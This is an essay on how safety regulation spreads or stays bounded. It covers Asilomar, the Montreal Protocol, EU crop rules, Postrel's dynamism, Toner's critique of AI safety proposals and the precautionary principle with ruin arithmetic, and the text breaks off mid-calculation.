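### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene from a tumour virus and spread among people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that nearly all the work could resume under precautions matched to its likely danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them, and a few experiments would have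 to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. In one later series of experiments to test the original fear, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

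The rules came closer to spreading than this summary suggests. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976, and members of Congress introduced several bills to replace the guidelines with federal law, though none passed. The NIH's advisory committee later began reviewing human gene therapy trials and continued until 2019. In 1984 a campaign group used NEPA to stop the University of California from spraying potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage, on the ground that the NIH had not studied the environmental effects properly. The first such field tests did not go ahead until 1987. That obstacle came from NEPA, a general review law, at a time when the rules specific to genetic engineering were getting looser.

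The precautions may still have been necessary. Nobody knew in 1975 that the danger was small, and the experiments that reassured people took place under containment. The pause disrupted little research because it was short and covered only some experiments. It also had an advantage that few later rules share, because nearly everyone who could do the work belonged to a small profession and depended on a few funders.

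The Montreal Protocol of 1987 regulated a larger industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and freeze that of three related chemicals. Poorer countries had ten more years. Governments had to review the controls at least every four years using new scientific and economic evidence, and could grant exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

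The Montreal Protocol, a widely admired environmental treaty, expanded well beyond its original scope. Governments reviewed it in the 1990s and turned its cuts into complete phase-outs, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to nearly a hundred. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which companies had adopted largely as replacements for CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate, so a treaty written to address one danger now covers another as well.

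But refrigerators remained available as the Montreal Protocol expanded. Each extension named particular chemicals, and an amendment adding new ones bound only the countries that ratified it. Chemists did not need permission to invent new coolants. The protocol also had visible results. The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The protocol shows that a rule can expand a long way and still leave people free to innovate, provided that each expansion is targeted.

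### Modified crops in Europe

European rules on genetically modified crops are harder to judge. Since 1990 the European Union has required approval for each crop, based on its possible effects on health and the environment. In 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and the EU approved none for about five years. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Today European farmers commercially grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

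Critics see this as a safety rule that turned into a ban. By 2010, research projects funded by the European Commission, involving more than 500 groups over 25 years, had found no evidence that modified crops were riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. In 2018 the European Court of Justice extended the rules to gene editing, a newer method, but held that plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals were exempt, even though this alters DNA much less precisely.

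Defenders answer that safety was never the only purpose of the rules. Many Europeans wanted to know what they were eating, or to protect organic farms from stray pollen. Since 2015 national governments have been able to refuse a crop on grounds such as farm policy, without claiming that it is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. Europe also imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed, so it has not rejected the technology altogether. Some opponents think the ecological danger is real, and Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, thinks it could lead to ruin. The rules can also be loosened. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to ease them for many gene-edited plants. The case supports the critics on gene editing, because the rules were extended to a new technique without new evidence of danger.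 Much of the dispute over the older crops is about whether voters may reject a product they dislike.

### What kept some rules bounded

The useful test of a proposed safety rule is whether anybody can say in advance what evidence would relax it. Being able to measure the hazard does less to keep a rule narrow than it might seem. A Geiger counter detects radiation more easily than any test could detect a dangerous gene in 1975. But biologists could do experiments whose results would justify looser rules, and the NIH acted on those results. No such experiment was available for low doses of radiation.

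Substitutes also reduced resistance to restrictions. Chemical companies had less reason to fight the treaty because they could make money from replacements for CFCs. In Germany, coal made the nuclear closures easier to accept because it kept the electricity supply going. But a regulator has to compare the dangers of a substitute with those of the thing it replaces.

The clearest difference is who could block what. Under NEPA, a group that disliked a project could take it to court, and nobody had a comparable power to force a shorter review. In Europe, a minority of governments could hold up a genetically modified crop. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could refuse to ratify controls on a new chemical. The NIH could relax its guidelines without asking a court or Congress. A rule tends to get heavier when vetoes can block a new technology, but needs wide agreement to expand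 when they can block new rules.

None of these regimes had a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless someone renews it. The 1974 pause came closest, because it was meant to last only until the scientists had met. Regular review does not guarantee looser rules. When governments reviewed the Montreal Protocol, they mostly tightened it, in response to evidence that the ozone layer was in worse condition than they had thought.

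All of this rests on a handful of cases that people remember because they turned out dramatically. Critics cite nuclear power, and their opponents cite ozone. If governments had adopted 200 narrow safety rules since 1970 and 20 had spread badly, both sides could cite many true examples without showing how often rules spread. To find that rate, a researcher would have to list every rule of a certain kind adopted in a given period, including those nobody has written about, define spreading beforehand, and count the rules that spread. The features that seem to separate the cases also tend to occur together, so five or six examples cannot show which of them determined whether a rule spread.

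The cases show that narrow rules sometimes grow into general ones, but not always. They also make some future rules look riskier than others. A DNA screening rule with a published list and a procedure for removing sequences would resemble the NIH guidelines. The critics would have good reason to oppose a law resembling NEPA, such as one that let anyone sue to stop a biology project until its sponsors had studied all its possible effects.

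## Dynamism versus stasis as a way to judge technology policy, 1998–2025

A DNA screening list leaves biologists free to do anything not on it, whereas NEPA makes the sponsors of a large project wait while officials study its effects. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, who edited the libertarian magazine *Reason*, turned differences of this kind into a general way of judging policy. Postrel thought that attitudes to an open-ended future were replacing left and right as the main division in politics. Dynamists welcome a future that nobody designs and that emerges as people experiment, compete and respond to the results, while stasists want somebody to control the future. Her opening example is a 1995 television debate in which Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against new technology, kept agreeing with the conservative Pat Buchanan.

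Postrel divided stasists into reactionaries, who value stability and want to return to a real or imagined past, and technocrats, who value control and want change to follow a plan. Technocrats believe in the "one best way", an idea that spread from Frederick Taylor's methods for making factory work efficient. In 1974, for instance, American energy officials planned to ration petrol at up to 41 gallons a month per driver, but only 37 in cities with fair public transport and 33 where it was good. The officials faced Hayek's knowledge problem. *Progress and Its Enemies*, published by Knowledge Problem, traces Postrel's emphasis on decentralised experiment to Hayek.

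Postrel argues that reactionaries and technocrats have different ideals, but that technocrats build the licences, reviews and commissions that reactionaries then use to stop things. One of her examples is the silicone breast implant. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended most sales, with an exception for reconstruction after mastectomy. Its commissioner explained that the law required proof that the implants were safe, not proof that they were unsafe. Postrel partly attributed the decision to campaigners who disapproved of the implants, and wrote that there was no scientific evidence of serious harm. Later events supported her only in part. The FDA allowed silicone implants for cosmetic use again in 2006, but regulators later linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma.

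### Five rules for making rules

Postrel's dynamism includes rules. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2021), she wrote that reactionaries seek rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control outcomes, and dynamists look for rules that let people find better ways of doing things. A chapter of her book, also published in Reason as *The Bonds of Life*, lists five features of dynamist rules.

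1. **They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge.** The designers of Habitat, an online world of the 1980s, spent weeks building a treasure hunt that lasted less than a day because one player found a vital clue. They learned to let players invent their own games, which suited the players better.
2. **They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.** A shipping container fits ships, trains and lorries whatever is inside it, and the internet's basic protocols handle packets of data in the same way.
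3. **They permit credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments.** The economist Hernando de Soto imagined starting a button factory in Lima with a friend who had the sales contacts. If no court will enforce their 60–40 split, the friend goes into business with a relative who makes worse buttons.
4. **They protect criticism, competition and feedback.** In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Toyota eventually did it in three minutes, and American carmakers had to rethink their own methods.
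5. **They provide a framework within which people can create competing, more specific rules.** Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, experimented for over a decade before they found a fair rota for the best fishing spots. National law allowed them to make such an arrangement but did not tell them what it should be.

A fast-food chain can therefore impose the same menu everywhere, provided that its customers can eat somewhere else. The rules also need a state to enforce them. Postrel wanted courts to uphold contracts and police to stop people from silencing critics by force. She added that nobody should be able to conduct experiments "insulated from the effects of failure". She was thinking of protected businesses, but the condition also poses a problem for dangerous research, because other people suffer most of the harm when a laboratory releases a pathogen.

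### Who has to prove what

These five rules leave open how strong the case for a restriction must be. Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict an innovation. More, a philosopher who founded a movement for improving human beings through technology, was replying to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require innovators to prove that their work is safe. In his view, a restriction deserves consideration only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". Officials should then allow for people's ability to adapt, count the benefits that the restriction would sacrifice, and keep it in proportion to the danger.

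A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that every decision should have a trigger for officials to review it when conditions may have changed. American regulation would benefit from such triggers. A 2017 survey by the consultants Deloitte found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated.

More did not define "significant" or say which of his priorities should win when they conflict. He wanted to choose the measure with the highest expected value, but also to favour certain threats over uncertain ones. Suppose a government can either prevent an accident that will otherwise kill 1,000 people or remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million. Removing the pandemic risk would save 10,000 lives on average, but those deaths are far less certain. More also gave irreversible harm priority over temporary harm, so his principle is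 compatible with concern about extinction.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, calls a similar idea permissionless innovation. The Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* defines it as the view that people should be allowed to try new technologies and business models by default, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and that any problems can be dealt with later. The word "will" makes this burden of proof heavier than More's, because almost nobody can show that an engineered pandemic will happen, only that it might.

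Thierer's later writing on AI is less strict. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life and limb. He thought autonomous weapons met this test and some police uses of profiling software might. The "or" leaves unclear whether a harm must have all of these features or only one. If it must have all of them, hardly any existential risk qualifies, since few people think extinction is both highly probable and immediate. If one is enough, a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe qualifies, but so do motorcycles, because they directly threaten life and limb.

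For most AI, Thierer prefers remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law. These work much better for faulty appliances than for engineered viruses. He allows exceptions, and in an interview published by the Manhattan Institute he mentioned new drugs as an invention that might justify restriction. Postrel had listed FDA reviews among the tools that reactionaries use to deter new medical products, so she and Thierer could disagree about FDA review even though their outlooks are nearly the same.

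### Toner's test of AI safety proposals

Thierer recommended Postrel's book to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner (2025), in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, used it to explain why many people dislike the AI safety movement. Critics often call the movement's members anti-technology or afraid of all risk. Toner thought this was plainly wrong, because the members she knew were early adopters who admired the industrial revolution and liked long-shot bets with large payoffs. She thought critics were reacting to the stasism of some of the movement's proposals.

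Toner gave several examples. Many people in AI safety had long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and that a single one might be best. They thought a few developers would be easier for governments to supervise, and could more easily slow down together if they were close to human-level AI and did not yet know how to control it. Others wanted nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Toner's most extreme example was the worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, although she was unsure how far he meant it as a recommendation. She also disliked the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", because it encourages them to fix on one end state, usually a world where a single project has won.

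Licensing was popular for a few months in 2023. That July, a group of researchers published a white paper on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Some of them wrote in Lawfare that such models might give people significant help in acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The paper offered licences as one option among several, but according to Toner, people focused on existential risk treated them as the standard recommendation. She helped run two workshops on licensing that August, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least then. R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* records Thierer's earlier objection that governments would need "Orwellian" surveillance to catch unlicensed developers.

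The objection to nonproliferation is also practical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If a dangerous model leaks, a country that has relied on secrecy has few other defences. The essay also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to adopt harsher, less effective measures.

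Toner found that other AI safety proposals fit Postrel's rules. Transparency gives people information they can act on, helps them hold companies to their commitments, and makes criticism easier. Whistleblower protection does much the same. Outside auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises, and different auditors can develop competing standards. She also valued openly released models because many people can test and adapt them, but she wanted some precautionary friction before anyone released the most advanced ones.

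When people ask how else society could deal with a black ball, Toner replies that a real one would probably doom humanity anyway, that remedies designed for black balls can do damage in a world without any, and that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, meaning their risk depends on how society handles them. The point about grey technologies is the strongest. The claim about doom is weaker, because central control might still improve a probably doomed world's chances of survival.

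Toner still insisted that AI could end dynamism. AI systems might take over, people might use them to seize and keep power, or humanity might gradually hand over its decisions until it lost control. Postrel did not write directly about human agency, but Toner thought it was essential to Postrel's idea of dynamism. An economy in which machines invented and traded while people were dead or powerless would not count as dynamic, however quickly it grew. By the same reasoning, preventing these outcomes by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. Toner admitted that she had no full solution.

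### Whether dynamism needs a slower world

One critic replied to Toner that her distinction was important but that naive dynamism is fragile when technology moves fast. Postrel's rules depend on lasting commitments and on specific arrangements that people refine over years, as the fishers of Alanya did. Both need the world to stay fairly predictable. The argument comes from the theory of repeated games, in which people cooperate because they expect to deal with one another again under the same conditions.

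Suppose two AI companies agree to share reports of dangerous failures. Each gains 3 units a year while both keep the agreement. A company that cheats gains 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, because the other stops cooperating. Each year, new technology may make the arrangement irrelevant, after which neither company gains anything from it. If the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 30 units on average and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is only 40 per cent, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Faster change therefore makes cheating the more rewarding choice, even though neither company has become less honest.

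The critic also pointed out that freedom for AI companies can reduce everybody else's ability to plan. The critic distinguished building more of what people already understand, such as houses and power stations, from technologies that change the conditions of life in unpredictable ways. On this view, most innovation should go ahead freely, but a few fields, including smarter-than-human AI, call for great caution and a collective decision, so a moderate speed for all technology is the wrong response.

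The argument is sound but incomplete, because speed harms planners as well. Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* (1970) inspired much of the reply, expected technocracy to fail because it was too slow. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst interviewed by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, has warned that early rules could address the wrong problem with the wrong tools. He opposed one Californian AI bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. New technology can also make promises easier to check, which would help cooperation. Whether fast change weakens dynamist institutions therefore depends on what is changing, and the reply gives no way to measure this.

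### A hairdressing licence and an honest label

Postrel's framework works well on New York's licence for hairdressers. In 1966 Vidal Sassoon, famous for precise haircuts that needed no perm, refused to take the state's test because it covered finger waving and reverse pincurls, methods he had spent his career replacing. The licence took no account of what he and his customers knew, and it was based on a list of particular techniques rather than a general rule. It stopped him from showing that his way was better, and it allowed no competing standard. It does reasonably well only on commitments, since customers can rely on every licensed hairdresser having passed the same test. The licence deserves this poor result because customers can judge a haircut for themselves and a bad one grows out.

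But a licence to keep smallpox virus would do nearly as badly under Postrel's rules as the hairdressing licence, even though an escaped virus could kill people with no connection to the laboratory. Officials would overrule what individual scientists knew, specify equipment and procedures, shut out unlicensed rivals, and forbid anyone to opt for another standard. Postrel's rules cover who controls an activity and how, but not how much harm a mistake could do or whether anyone could reverse it. Those last two considerations would decide whether a licence for frontier AI made sense, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

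Postrel quotes a disclosure rule from the technology writer Esther Dyson, who proposed that online services should label themselves clearly and honestly and then do what they had promised. The rule passes all five tests because users act on their own judgement, the duty is the same for every service, promises become enforceable, critics can compare what firms say with what they do, and people can choose among different sets of terms. A rule requiring AI companies to publish their safety tests and follow their stated safety policies would pass for the same reasons.

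However, a label protects only people who can read it and choose something else. A company could truthfully disclose that its model gives expert help to people making pathogens. Customers could then switch to a safer model, but that would not protect the people those pathogens eventually harmed. Disclosure rules may also become more restrictive over time, as NEPA did once opponents began to sue over the quality of the reviews it required.

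Postrel asked whether people see mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment. She treated the answer as a sign of their outlook, but it also depends on the mistake. In her example from the game Habitat, a few players found they could buy dolls from one machine for 75 tokens and sell them to another for 100. They did the same with crystal balls, and overnight they increased the money supply fivefold. Postrel took this to show how little central designers can foresee. It also shows how quickly a few people can exploit an unnoticed flaw, and outside a game the results might be much harder to undo.

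The framework is also unclear about rules that keep competition open. Postrel wanted no permanent winners, and quoted the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's view that investors must not be able to stop others from proving them wrong. Yet she listed antitrust law among the tools that people use against innovative retailers. If one AI company got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, competition could end without a government order. Breaking up the company or making it share access would require central authority, and the five rules are little help in distinguishing such a measure from one that merely protects weaker firms.

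Her test does reliably identify central control and plans with a fixed end state, so it counts against a single AI project and Bostrom's surveillance system, which would leave people nowhere else to go. It counts much less clearly against existential security, a lasting low level of risk, because that fixes only one feature of the future and leaves people free to disagree about the rest. The objection becomes serious when keeping risk low requires a single authority that nobody can replace.

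## The precautionary principle: incoherent in general, defensible against ruin?

Postrel's five rules cover who controls an activity but not how much harm a mistake could do. The precautionary principle starts from that harm. In its familiar form, "better safe than sorry", it calls for action against a serious danger before anyone has proved the danger is real. Critics of existential security often treat the whole project as an application of this principle, which they regard as discredited. Some of the principle's more than twenty versions deserve that reputation, but the one that best fits existential risk is much narrower than the one critics usually attack.

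### Weak, strong and super-strong wordings

In the mid-1970s West Germany based its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. Andreessen has said that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) instead traces it to worries about acid rain, pollution of the North Sea and climate change. The idea then spread through international agreements, and at least fourteen international documents included a version of it by the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002).

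The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Two years earlier, ministers at a European conference had adopted nearly the same sentence without the word "cost-effective". Lawyers and philosophers call the Rio wording weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction and leaves everything else open, including who bears the burden of proof.

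In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and signed a much stronger statement. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm was serious or irreversible. They did not mention cost, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, went further in testimony to a US Senate committee in 2002. He said that where a risk of significant damage was uncertain, the activity should stop until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the super-strong form and points out that, taken literally, it requires complete certainty, a higher standard of proof than criminal courts require. Wildavsky attacked this rule as trial without error.

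The Rio wording is enough to justify DNA synthesis screening, because the possible damage is irreversible and screening is cheap. A law requiring AI developers to prove their models safe before release would need a stronger version of the principle, something like the Wingspread statement, which is harder to defend.

### Risks on every side

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) did not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. He objected to the strong form, which he took to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that the strong form gives no guidance because regulation also creates risks, so a regulator who applied it consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting.

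Regulation can do harm by taking away benefits. If a government demands years of extra tests on a new medicine, it protects patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting. Regulation can also push people towards something worse, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. And, as Wildavsky argued, the cost of regulation can kill people by making them poorer.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how these risks can add up. A proposal to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Regulatory spending was also estimated to cause one extra death, through lower incomes, for every $7 million to $50 million spent. At those rates, the new limit would have caused between four and about 30 deaths a year. Officials also feared that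 some households would respond to more expensive tap water by digging private wells, which often contained more arsenic. The strong principle ruled out both the old limit and the new one, since either might kill people.

Sunstein thought people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they assume nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, for instance, many people took precautions that involved extra driving, and some of these precautions probably put them in more danger.

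The philosopher Neil Manson parodied the principle by comparing it with Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of an infinite loss is enough to decide how to act. But anyone can invent a possible catastrophe. If a government cuts carbon emissions in case global warming proves catastrophic, the cuts might cause a depression, the depression might bring a demagogue to power, and the demagogue might start a nuclear war. So if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid burning coal, the cuts must be forbidden too.

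These arguments defeat a rule that treats every conceivable harm alike, but they are weaker against a rule that applies only to large harms with a credible cause. Sunstein allowed that someone might invoke the principle against global warming by arguing that its risks far exceed those of cutting emissions, though he thought this amounted to weighing one risk against another. He also accepted that the principle can do some practical good when officials neglect distant dangers.

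Even so, restricting the principle to catastrophes does not remove the problem entirely. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed new guidance for American regulators and noted that many choices risk catastrophe either way. Research on dangerous viruses might help stop the next pandemic or might start it. Missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke the escalation that leads to one.

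### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal attack in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He turned the principle into precise rules and proved that they contradict other rules most people would want to keep. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) simplified Peterson's two theorems and extended them to cases Peterson had not covered.

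One theorem concerns the rule of preferring whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and treating options as equally good when the chances are equal. Suppose one kind of catastrophe would kill half of humanity and another would kill everyone. Policy A carries a 2 per cent chance of the smaller catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of the larger. Policy B carries a 1 per cent chance of the smaller and a 2 per cent chance of the larger. Both have a 3 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the rule treats them as equally good. Yet A is obviously better, by the principle that making a worse outcome less likely improves an option if everything else stays the same. The rule is therefore inconsistent with that principle. As Stewart acknowledges, a defender of precaution can easily avoid the conflict by dropping the part of the rule about ties and letting other considerations decide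 them.

Peterson's other theorem is harder to avoid because it assumes a much weaker precautionary rule, which requires rejecting an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe and the chances are not negligible. Peterson showed that this rule conflicts with accepting trade-offs, in which a better chance of a good result can make up for some increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

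Thomas Boyer-Kassem, another philosopher, objected that this assumes people can compare everything they value on one scale, although the principle matters most when they cannot. Daniel Steel doubted that anyone could say, except arbitrarily, exactly how much extra risk a given benefit would offset. Stewart's version of the proof avoids both objections because it needs only one pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable. It doesn't require an exact offset, a complete ranking of the options or precise probabilities.

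With the premises reduced this far, the contradiction between them is easy to see. Logic cannot settle whether it is ever right to accept the extra risk. But someone who never accepts it would have to turn down a cure for malaria that raised the chance of some catastrophe from two in a million to three in a million, unless such chances counted as negligible, and few people would do that. The theorem is therefore an argument against giving precaution an absolute veto, but not against giving it a great deal of weight.

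Stewart describes one way to give it weight, a two-step rule that draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of a new technology proving harmful is between zero and 10 per cent. Launching it freely is worth 100 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. Launching it with safeguards is worth 80 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. Banning it is worth 40 either way.

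The first step is to discard any option that is not best under at least one probability that experts allow. The free launch is best if the probability is zero, with an expected value of 100, and the launch with safeguards is best if it is 10 per cent, with an expected value of 62. The ban is never best, so it is discarded. The second step is to choose the remaining option with the higher expected value under the least favourable probability. That value is 62 for the launch with safeguards and −10 for the free launch, so the rule selects the launch with safeguards. A regulator who looked only at worst outcomes would have chosen the ban.

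Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and weigh everything else afterwards. That version will appeal more to someone who thinks nothing compensates for extinction, and less to someone impressed by Peterson's theorem.

### When the worst case should decide

It is sometimes sensible to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is known as the maximin rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of two offers. Under the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and under the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second offer, because its worst outcome is much less bad.

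Gardiner argued in 2006 that regulators should follow this rule when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He took these three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. He added that the threat must be realistic, which deals with Manson's demagogue. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were reasonable candidates for the rule.

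Sunstein (2024) examined this argument in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. Sunstein worried that Gardiner's conditions made the rule trivial, because everyone will agree to avoid a catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing. Real disputes arise when precaution is expensive, and he noted that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, money and safety. He also imagined a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent whatever was needed to remove even a few of them, it might have nothing left for ordinary dangers that were almost certain to occur.

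Gardiner's condition that decision-makers care little for the gains separates the proposals in this debate quite well. Honest biologists lose little when a firm checks their DNA orders. A worldwide halt to AI research would mean giving up a great deal, so anyone who wants one needs a different argument, probably one that estimates the danger. Gardiner's conditions are also easier to misjudge than they look. Sunstein remarked that the example of genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster's similar example of nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

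Phillips-Robins argues that regulators never lack probabilities altogether, because they have to choose something, and any choice implies a bet on what is likely. On this view, a man who takes the New York subway to work must think a terrorist attack that day very unlikely, even if he says the odds can't be known. This kind of argument goes back to Milton Friedman. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He admits, though, that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually give a range, and sometimes that is enough to decide. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it.

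Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* proposed two narrower principles. The first is that regulators should take improbable catastrophes seriously and pay for some margin of safety against them, as long as they also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. The second is that when harm is irreversible, regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open until they know more.

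Economists call the benefit of keeping options open "option value," and Kaivanto traces the idea to a 1974 paper on wilderness by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Suppose a dam is worth 100 if a government builds it today and 95 if it waits a year. The valley the dam would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or 180, and ecologists will know which in a year. Building today yields 100, and promising never to build yields 90 on average. Waiting yields 137.5 on average, because the government then builds only if the valley proves worthless.

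This is a good argument for short delays in which people expect to learn something. It is a much weaker one for a halt with no end date and no research programme, since the value of waiting comes from what people learn in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a treatment arrives.

### The mathematics of ruin

Ruin is the most extreme kind of irreversible harm, a loss from which a system cannot recover. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, cannot keep playing to win it back. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) confine the principle to risks of ruin. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, even if it is severe. Where harm could spread through a whole system and destroy it, they want an activity's proponents to show with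 near-certainty that the activity is safe.

They reject the familiar complaint that nobody could cross a road under such a rule, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everyone else to be run over and may even make other people more careful. They also approve of the bottom-up tinkering that dynamists admire, because they think progress has come from experiments whose failures stayed small.

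The case for treating ruin differently rests on what happens when people keep taking small risks. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, a single exposure looks harmless, but the chance of ruin rises to about 1 per cent after 100 exposures, 9.5 per cent after 1,000, 63 per cent after 10,000 and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Each decision may seem reasonable on its own, but anyone who accepts one for that reason must also accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat ruin as if it were inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

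That conclusion assumes that the chance of ruin never falls. In Ord's example, a 1 per cent risk shrinks by a tenth each century, so the risks over all centuries add up to only 10 per cent and the chance of survival stays near 90 per cent. In general, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the sum of the risks is finite. If the risk fell more slowly, from 1 per cent to a half, a third and a quarter of 1 per cent and so on, the sum would grow without limit and ruin would eventually be certain, though humanity would still have an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million centuries.

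The number of exposures matters just as much. Ten thousand exposures take a million years at one per century, but only a century at 100 per year. The formula is therefore more alarming for experiments that many laboratories run every week, such as those that make viruses more contagious, than for something humanity does once. In either case, it supports reducing the risk over time, which is what existential security means, but it does not show that people must refuse every risk along the way.

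To apply the principle, someone must also decide which risks of ruin are genuine. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops because the plants can breed with wild ones and spread irreversibly, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. They exempt vaccines. They also exempt small-scale nuclear power, because scientists have studied its dangers thoroughly and the harm would be local. They dismiss the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

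But something can spread, and so be hard to undo, without being disastrous. A gene for insect resistance, for example, could cross into wild plants and do little harm. Taleb and colleagues reply that decades without visible harm prove nothing about a rare disaster, whereas nature has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years. That difference in track record is real, but an engineered virus fits their principle far better than maize does, because biologists can describe, step by step, how it might kill a large part of humanity.

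Taleb and colleagues also limit what a government may do to prevent ruin. They favour removing the source of a danger or putting up barriers that stop harm from spreading. They oppose adding new structures to ward off the danger, since the side effects may create the very risks those structures were meant to prevent. A government that followed this advice could stop a dangerous experiment but, as dynamists would agree, would have a hard time justifying the surveillance system in Bostrom's vulnerable world paper.

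### When every option could end in ruin

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it never ends, so even the smallest chance of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. This reasoning works if one option carries no risk of ruin. But a society that stopped inventing would still face asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and the nuclear weapons it already had, which is one reason the physicist David Deutsch regards stagnation as dangerous.

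Suppose that going ahead with a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin and stopping it carries a 0.1 per cent chance. With an infinite cost, the expected values are

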